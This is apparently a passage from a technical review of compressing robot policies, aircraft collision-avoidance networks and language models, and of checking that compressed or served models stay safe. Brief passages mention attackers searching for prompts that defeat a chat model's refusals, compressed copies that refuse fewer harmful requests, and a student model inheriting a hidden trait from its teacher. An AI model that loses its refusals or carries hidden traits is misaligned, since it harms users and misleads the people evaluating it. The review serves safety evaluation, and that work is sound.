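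On a small onboard computer, the original OpenVLA took 797 milliseconds to produce an action. Pruning made it 1.83 times as fast, and the repaired version was 1.75 times as fast as the original at r = 200 and 1.48 times at r = 500. The version that produced the main success figures was therefore not the fastest.

### Copying the original or practising the task

Retraining restores more than the weight correction does. Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation*, removed 63% of the language part of OpenVLA-OFT, and the model's success rate on LIBERO-Long fell from 93.2% to 0.8%. They narrowed the inside of each layer but kept the vectors passed between layers at full size, so they could train the pruned model to match the original's internal vectors number by number while it also learned the recorded actions.

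After about 8 hours of retraining on one GPU, success was back to 89.7%. Most of the recovery came from ordinary retraining, which teaches only the recorded actions and reached 87.6% on its own. Matching internal states made a larger difference in a second policy, CogACT. With 72% of its language part removed, CogACT succeeded 46.5% of the time after ordinary retraining and 68.6% with internal matching, compared with 67.2% for the original. When Kim and colleagues removed 45% or less, the two kinds of retraining gave about the same results.

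On a real robot arm, a policy with 72% of its language part removed succeeded in 77.5% of trials after internal matching and 59.5% after ordinary retraining. It ran 2.23 times as fast as the original.

These policies learned only from recordings and still worked when they controlled the robot, so compounding error does not rule out offline recovery. But the standard tests resembled the recordings. Three OpenVLA-OFT policies, pruned by different rules and then retrained the same way, scored between 87.4% and 90.5% on the standard tests. On a version with altered conditions, such as new camera positions, they scored 63.4%, 58.6% and 50.1%.

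The alternative is to let the pruned policy practise the task and to reward it for succeeding. *SPAR* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) prunes π0.5, retrains it on demonstrations, and then uses reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. The table gives average success on LIBERO.

| Language part removed | Speed | Before reinforcement learning | After |
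| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1.00 | 96.80% | 97.70% |
| 68% | 1.78 | 95.90% | 97.80% |
| 82% | 1.89 | 92.30% | 96.50% |
| 96% | 1.98 | 84.55% | 93.45% |

The smallest policy regained most of its ability and ran at 1.98 times the original speed. With 68% removed, the policy already ran at 1.78 times that speed and did as well as the original did after the same practice. Pruning further to the smallest policy lowered success by more than four points.

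The closest comparison between the two approaches comes from RLRC, an earlier method that Kim and colleagues cite. RLRC also pruned OpenVLA-OFT, at a nominal ratio of 90%, then used retraining and reinforcement learning to raise success on long tasks from zero to 94.8%, slightly above the unpruned model. At the same ratio, internal matching reached 88.6%, compared with 93.2% for its own unpruned model. RLRC needed a simulator and about 320 GPU-hours, 40 times as many as internal matching.

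Internal matching pulls the policy toward everything the original does in the recorded situations, including behaviour that no reward measures, whereas a reward that counts only finished tasks ignores side effects. A high success rate after recovery is therefore weak evidence that the rate of unsafe episodes has also returned to its original level.

### Choosing what to prune

Most pruning methods use an importance score to select what to remove, and they calculate that score without letting the policy act. In *PruneCheck*, Tran, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on eight released versions of VLA-Adapter, a robot policy whose action module reads its language model through 24 connections. They asked which single connection would be enough if they removed the other 23.

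Block Influence, a published score, measures how much a layer changes its input. Choosing a connection by this score gave a sufficient one for only two of the eight versions. One of the wrong choices reduced success from 100% to 0%, and another reduced it from 96.0% to 14.7%. Each connection also has a learned gate that scales what passes through, and choosing the connection with the largest gate worked for five versions.

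Tran and colleagues instead use scores only to decide which candidates to try first. They then run the original policy, the policy with one candidate connection and the policy with no connections, all from the same 150 starting positions. To compare two policies, they look only at the starts where one succeeded and the other failed. If one policy succeeded on eight of those starts and the other on two, the difference could easily be due to chance.

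This procedure found a sufficient connection for all eight versions, with changes in success between −2.0 and +3.3 points. It took 6 to 9 GPU-hours per version. The connection it found was the last one every time, so always keeping the last one would have worked as well here. After seeing the largest gate fail, the researchers added the rule of trying the last connection next, then confirmed it on two more versions. They also used Block Influence, which was designed to choose whole layers, for a different purpose. All the robot tests were in simulation, and testing from 150 starts can miss a small drop in success.

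Removing 23 connections cut the arithmetic in the action module by 82% but the total time per decision by only 1.8%, which was within measurement noise.

### When a less faithful policy acts better

The comparisons so far treat the original policy's behaviour as the standard, but a slow policy acts on old information. If an object moves at 10 centimetres a second and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to decide, the object moves 3 centimetres between the camera image and the robot's action.

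Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Speedup Paradox*, measured this effect with policies that refine each action in several steps. Using fewer steps is faster but gives cruder actions. The table shows success in four simulated physics tasks, first with the simulation paused while the policy computed, and then with the delay the researchers measured on a 15-watt robot computer. A single step was fast enough to cause no delay in the simulator.

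| Task | 1 step | 5 steps, no delay | 5 steps, real delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catcher | 95.3% | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Car | 98.4% | 99.2% | 82.0% |
| Catapult | 55.5% | 68.0% | 47.7% |
| Half-cheetah | 67.2% | 89.8% | 84.4% |

With no delay, the five-step policy always did better than the one-step policy. With real delay, the one-step policy did better on every task except half-cheetah, where the quality of the action mattered more than its timing. A fidelity test on stored images would not detect this, because both policies receive the same image however long they take to respond.

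Cutting refinement steps to make a policy faster can also go too far. When a real robot arm had to grasp a cube on a moving conveyor, a policy with one refinement step scored 0 out of 60. On a 30-watt computer, four steps scored 45 and sixteen scored 26. On a faster graphics card, four steps scored 48 and sixteen scored 50. The best number of steps therefore depends on the hardware as well as the task.

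When objects stay still, fast but crude decisions can make a task take longer. Suppose a robot computes for 0.5 seconds and then moves for 1 second, and needs 20 of these rounds to finish a task, which takes 30 seconds. Halving the computing time shortens each round to 1.25 seconds, but if clumsier movements raise the number of rounds to 25, the task takes about 31 seconds. Wang and colleagues saw this effect on the real arm with the faster card, where the most refined policy finished about 17% sooner than the crudest.

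The same trade-off appears in decisions about live text. In *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), a fast model called Jev scored 6 to 13 points higher than three slower models at keeping the right decision in place as new text arrived. With no time limit, its accuracy was 27 to 38 points lower than theirs. But switching off reasoning in one of the slower models, which saved about a second per answer, lowered its accuracy by 46 points and also lowered its live score.

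Once a policy is fast enough for its task, more speed brings little benefit. *System-One RSI* (2026) reports that this threshold was typically about 0.28 seconds in experiments with agents in changing environments. Staggering several requests can produce decisions more often, but each decision is still based on an image as old as before.

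## Can a tolerance be set within which a faster policy is known to be safe?

For some physical systems, engineers can calculate how far a faster policy may depart from its reference before it could break a safety limit. The calculation requires a mathematical model of the system and a precise list of what must not happen. Neither exists for a general chat model, so a tolerance can limit how much its answers change but not how much harm those changes cause.

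### A controller designed to survive errors

Model predictive control runs a machine or a chemical plant by constant replanning. At every step, the controller finds the best sequence of actions over the next stretch of time, carries out the first one and plans again. Solving a new optimization problem at each step can be too slow for cheap hardware. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, trained a small neural network to copy the controller's decisions, and built the tolerance into the controller first:

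1. Choose the largest error η that any action may contain.
2. Design the slow controller so that it provably keeps the system within its limits even if every action is wrong by up to η.
3. Train the network on this controller's decisions.
4. Run the network in simulation from random starting points, and check at every step that its action is within η of the controller's.

A network whose output stays within η of the slow controller's output behaves exactly like the slow controller with small errors added. The proof already allows for such errors, so it also applies to the network.

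The test case was a simulated chemical reactor, which the controller had to hold at an unstable operating point by adjusting the coolant flow. The permitted error was 0.0051 on a scale from 0 to 2, or about 0.26% of the range. Even errors this small can build up over a 180-step plan, so the controller has to plan more cautiously, within limits that are about 27% narrower by the last step. An older design method would have permitted an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could realistically learn to meet.

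The network took 3 milliseconds per decision and the controller it copied took 710, so the network was more than 200 times as fast. Preparing and checking the network took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

### How many test runs are enough?

Random test runs can't prove that a violation never happens, but they can show that it is rare. Suppose that at least 1% of runs contain a violation. The chance that n independent runs contain none is then at most 0.99ⁿ. To bring this chance below 1%,

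0.99ⁿ < 0.01, so n > ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2

If 459 runs contain no violation, a tester can be 99% confident that the true violation rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million runs without a violation. The samples have to be independent, so all the steps of one run count as a single sample.

Hertneck and colleagues needed far more than 459 runs because their network sometimes exceeded the permitted error. It stayed within η throughout 99.87% of 34,980 runs, which leaves about 45 that did not. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of error for any observed rate:

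margin = √( ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 34,980) ) ≈ 0.0087

Subtracting the margin from 0.9987 gives 0.99, so they conclude with 99% confidence that the network is safe from at least 99% of starting points. Their procedure lets the tester add runs until the check succeeds, which raises the chance of passing by luck above the stated 1%. This hardly matters here, because the bound from Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. An exact binomial calculation from the same counts puts the share of runs with an excessive error below about 0.2%. Even those runs may have been safe, since an excessive error only means that the proof no longer applies.

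### Compressing an aircraft's decision table

ACAS Xu is a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Every second, it uses the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft to choose one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The original design uses a table that scores each advisory in 120 million situations. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, but it would have to be below about 120 megabytes to fit on older certified aircraft computers.

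Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced the table with a 2.4-megabyte network. Training it to minimise the squared error in the scores preserved only 72 to 74% of the turn advisories, because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores. Penalising errors more heavily when they could change the ranking raised the share preserved to 90 to 94%. Over the whole table, the network then chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of situations.

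The compressed version saved memory but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Splitting it into 45 small networks, only one of which runs at a time, made it slightly faster than the table. The researchers then simulated 10 million encounters.

| Version | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters in which a turn reversed direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
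| First set of 45 networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| Final set of 45 networks | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The first set of networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table. One cause was a sudden jump in the table's scores, which a smooth network reproduces badly. Another was the training penalty, which had improved the ranking of advisories but also made the networks exaggerate the gap between the best and the second best. The aircraft's software adjusts the scores before choosing an advisory, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early, and the exaggerated gaps kept these adjustments from changing the choice. A copy can therefore rank the right advisory first and still fail if other software relies on its scores.

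Accounting for the adjustments during training fixed most of the problem. The final networks had slightly fewer near-collisions than the table, but if every encounter counts equally, the difference is only about 20 in 10 million encounters, which could be due to chance.

An average over the whole table can also hide errors where they matter most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five widely studied ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks matched 92 to 99% of the entries that advise no turn, but only 57 to 70% of those that advise one. These tables are larger than the one from 2018, so the networks may have learned from a different version, which would explain part of the gap. But an average can hide such errors whichever version is used. If nine situations in ten need no turn, a network that matches 98%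 of those and 60% of the rest still agrees with the table 94% of the time.

### What formal verification proved

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested whether 45 ACAS Xu networks obeyed ten rules for every input in a given range. Each unit in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are active, the network reduces to linear equations, and a solver can determine whether any input breaks a rule. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns of activity, so Reluplex decides whether a unit is active only when it has to, and eliminates many patterns at once. If it finds no input that breaks a rule, it has proved that rule, even for inputs that fall between the table's entries.

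Six of the ten rules held in every network they applied to. Two of them forbid the "clear of conflict" advisory when the other aircraft is directly ahead. A seventh rule held in 41 networks, but the solver ran out of time on the other four. The solver also ran out of time on an eighth rule, which applied to one network. The last two rules were false. The researchers judged one of these failures acceptable. The other revealed an input for which the network's output differed from the table's, and they planned to retrain that network.

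Each of these rules concerns a single decision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether a sequence of decisions keeps the aircraft apart. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, advisories that take effect instantly, and another aircraft that flies straight. They started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether an ordinary encounter could lead there. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid.

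The search usually found a failure within a minute, and the original networks led to near-collisions in the same encounters. In one, a faster aircraft approached from behind, and the network turned the slower aircraft back into its path. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the version with rounded inputs, and only at restricted speeds. One proof covers a protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Another covers a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the protected aircraft and 185 for the other. The original networks failed at 964 feet per second, just below the range in the first proof.

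Random testing finds such cases very slowly. When the vertical separation was changing, there was an average of 0.07 near-collisions per 1.5 million random encounters, or about one in 21 million. However, Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so the original table might fail in some of the same encounters, in which case a perfect copy would fail there too.

### Storing the exceptions

A table has a finite number of entries, so a developer can check all of them. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding every input to a grid before it reaches the network, so that testing each grid point covers every input the network can receive.

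Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, also correct the errors that such a check finds. They run the network on every grid point, store the right advisory wherever the network is wrong, and have the system check this list first. The system then matches the table at every grid point, however poor the network is, but a poorer network needs a longer list. They tested the method on two simplified collision-avoidance systems, where the best networks got at least 97% of the entries right. Together with its list, the network was nearly 1,000 times smaller than the table in one system and more than 10 times smaller in the other. The full-scale systems have up to 10,000 times as many situations, so these savings may not carry over.

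Boniol and colleagues convert each table into a binary decision diagram instead of using a network. The diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions that stores identical branches only once. One of the five diagrams, with 483,638 nodes, gives exactly the table's advisory for every entry. However, the diagrams omit the scores. Julian and colleagues say the full system needs these to average over uncertain positions and to handle several intruders, so even an exact copy of the table's choices may not be able to replace the table.

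Nobody can check a language model this way. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ texts of only ten tokens.

### A tolerance for generated text

Confident Adaptive Language Modeling, the early-exit method of Schuster and colleagues, replaces the exhaustive check with a statistical one. Given a limit δ on the average dissimilarity between fast and full answers, and a probability ε of missing it, the search for the fastest exit rule goes like this:

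1. Measure confidence at each layer as the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens. The model stops at the first layer where the gap reaches a threshold λ.
2. Start with a strict threshold and lower it in steps, for example of 0.05.
3. At each threshold, answer n sample prompts with both the early-exit model and the full one, and compute the average dissimilarity Ê on a scale from 0 to 1.
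4. Accept the threshold if Ê is below δ and exp(−2n(δ − Ê)²) ≤ ε.
5. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the measured average can be at most 0.061 for 1,000 prompts and 0.088 for 10,000, so a larger sample permits earlier exits. Schuster and colleagues use a somewhat tighter formula than the one in step 4.

If the search stops at the first failure, it can get past the first threshold that truly breaks the limit only if that threshold passes by luck, which has a probability of at most ε. A developer who made the common mistake of trying 20 thresholds and keeping the fastest one that passed would have 20 chances of a lucky result.

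The table shows the results for a model with eight decoder layers and ε = 0.05.

| Task | Layers per token, δ = 0.1 | Speedup | Layers per token, δ = 0.25 | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising news | 5.73 | 1.41 | 2.62 | 2.57 |
| English to French | 3.35 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.83 |
| Answering questions | 1.65 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 1.88 |

The other form of the guarantee, which compares both models' outputs with acceptable answers, gave the largest speedup, 3.53 times on summaries with an allowed loss of 0.05. Checking confidence at every layer adds so much arithmetic that, on summaries with δ = 0.1, the early-exit model did more than twice as much as the full one. It still finished sooner because the checks can run alongside the next layer.

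The limit applies to the average answer, so with δ = 0.1, one answer in ten could have nothing in common with the full model's if the rest were identical. Nothing connects δ to harm, either. The reactor's tolerance came from a model of how coolant errors affect the reactor, but the user of a language model picks δ without such a model. Adding "not" to a sentence of medical advice can reverse its meaning while barely changing a score based on shared words.

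### When the inputs change

All these guarantees cover only the situations that someone sampled or modelled. The reactor's runs began at random points in a simulation, and the aircraft proofs apply only to an intruder that flies straight. Schuster and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same source as the sample prompts.

Total variation gives a worst case for how much a change of inputs can matter. Let P be the distribution of situations in testing and Q the distribution in use. For any loss between 0 and 1, such as dissimilarity or the occurrence of a violation,

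average loss in use ≤ average loss in testing + TV(P, Q)

If the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is 0.2, limiting average dissimilarity to 0.1 in the test guarantees only that it won't exceed 0.3 in use. The real increase may be much smaller, but the original test can't show that.

Deliberate attacks are a harder case because attackers search for failures. Bak and Tran's backward search quickly found failures that random encounters almost never produce, and a person can similarly search for a prompt that defeats a chat model's refusals. A violation rate of one in a million on ordinary prompts offers little protection once someone has found such a prompt and can reuse it.

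### Is the served model the one that was tested?

A guarantee for one build doesn't apply if the provider runs another. Many people use open models through a company's servers, and the company may quantize the model to save money without saying so. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check for this using only the text the service returns.

The auditor chooses some prompts, such as 25 openings of Wikipedia articles, and draws about ten answers to each from the official weights and ten from the service. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. The test statistic is

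D = similarity within the official sample + similarity within the service's sample − 2 × similarity between the samples

If two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average and two from different sources match at 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the sources are identical, D should be close to zero. To see how large D gets by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two samples and recalculates it. The test compares distributions of sampled answers, so individual answers need not be identical.

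In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as quantization or a watermark, but it was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Although they counted a service as faithful if it used either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, the test flagged 11 of the 31. The false-alarm rate was at most 1% for each service, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected.

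The differences were sometimes large. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, a different model from a different developer. But the auditor cannot tell from a large D whether the provider quantized the model, fine-tuned it or used the wrong sampling settings. D is also only a moderate guide to quality, since differences in D accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between two services' programming accuracy. The auditor can choose prompts that test harmful requests, but a pass on encyclopedia text is weak evidence about refusals.

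Newer tools have not removed the difficulty. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) mentions Kimi Vendor Verifier, which checks other companies' deployments of one family of models, and a study that found output-based audits unreliable when a provider substitutes a quantized model or does so only some of the time. The formula for D suggests why partial substitution is hard to detect. If a provider sends a random share s of its requests to a cheaper copy, D falls to s² times its value under full substitution, so sending a fifth of them leaves only 4% of the signal.

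### Exact files that don't work

People who run models on their own computers usually download a file that someone else has quantized. Patodiya tested 305 files, 291 of them quantized, from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. He first tested each file on 15 easy programming tasks, then ran a full set of 164 on those that did much worse than higher-precision versions of the same model. Seven files solved at most six of the 164 tasks. All seven were nominally 2- or 3-bit versions of models with no more than 4 billion parameters.

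An earlier version of the study attributed the problem to faulty conversion. To test this, Patodiya rebuilt five of the files from the original weights using the same quantization recipe, and every stored number matched. The files would therefore have passed a check of their origin.

The recipe lacked calibration, which uses sample text to find which rounding errors matter most. Adding calibration for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B raised the score from 0 to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four failing settings, compared with 132 for the 4-bit file, but the fourth setting stayed poor. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family still worked with the uncalibrated recipe, so a developer can't approve a recipe once and apply it to every model.

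How people run a file also matters. Two community files solved only 16 and 18 tasks when the software put the prompts in the wrong chat format, but 98 and 101 with the right one.

The 15-task screen takes about 30 seconds per file. Patodiya further tested 66 files that passed it and found none broken. But only 56 of these were drawn at random, and a sample that small gives a 95% upper limit of 22 broken files among 223. The screen also tests only for near-total failure in Python programming, so a file that passes may still have lost many of its refusals.

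### What the EU code asks of a compressed model

The European code of practice waives outside evaluation for a "similarly safe or safer" model on three conditions, which address some risks of compression better than others. The first is that the model raises no materially different risk scenario. This should be easy to meet for a quantized copy with the same users and uses, but harder for a distilled student that can run on a phone, if wider access creates new ways to misuse the model.

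The second condition allows scores on light-weight capability benchmarks to rise by no more than a negligible margin. Most quantized copies and smaller students would meet it, because compression usually leaves capability unchanged or reduces it. Meeting it is useful evidence about dangerous knowledge, but a capability score can't show whether a model has become more willing to share what it knows. The margin also depends on the size of the test. On 500 questions with a score near 70%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a small real increase could go unnoticed.

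The third condition is that the developer knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. A copy should fail this condition if the developer has tested it and the original on the same harmful requests and found that the copy refuses far fewer of them. But a developer who never runs that test won't have this result, and so has less to disclose. The condition also doesn't exclude a student model that has picked up a hidden trait from its teacher if the developer doesn't know about the trait.

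A paired test with a limit chosen in advance would close much of this gap. If the developer randomly draws 459 harmful requests from those the original refuses, and the copy refuses them all, the developer can be 99% confident that the copy complies with fewer than 1% of such requests. Many chat models would fail this test even without compression, because their refusals vary between runs. A workable limit would have to apply to how much more often the copy complies than the original does when rerun on the same requests, and measuring a small increase takes many more requests.
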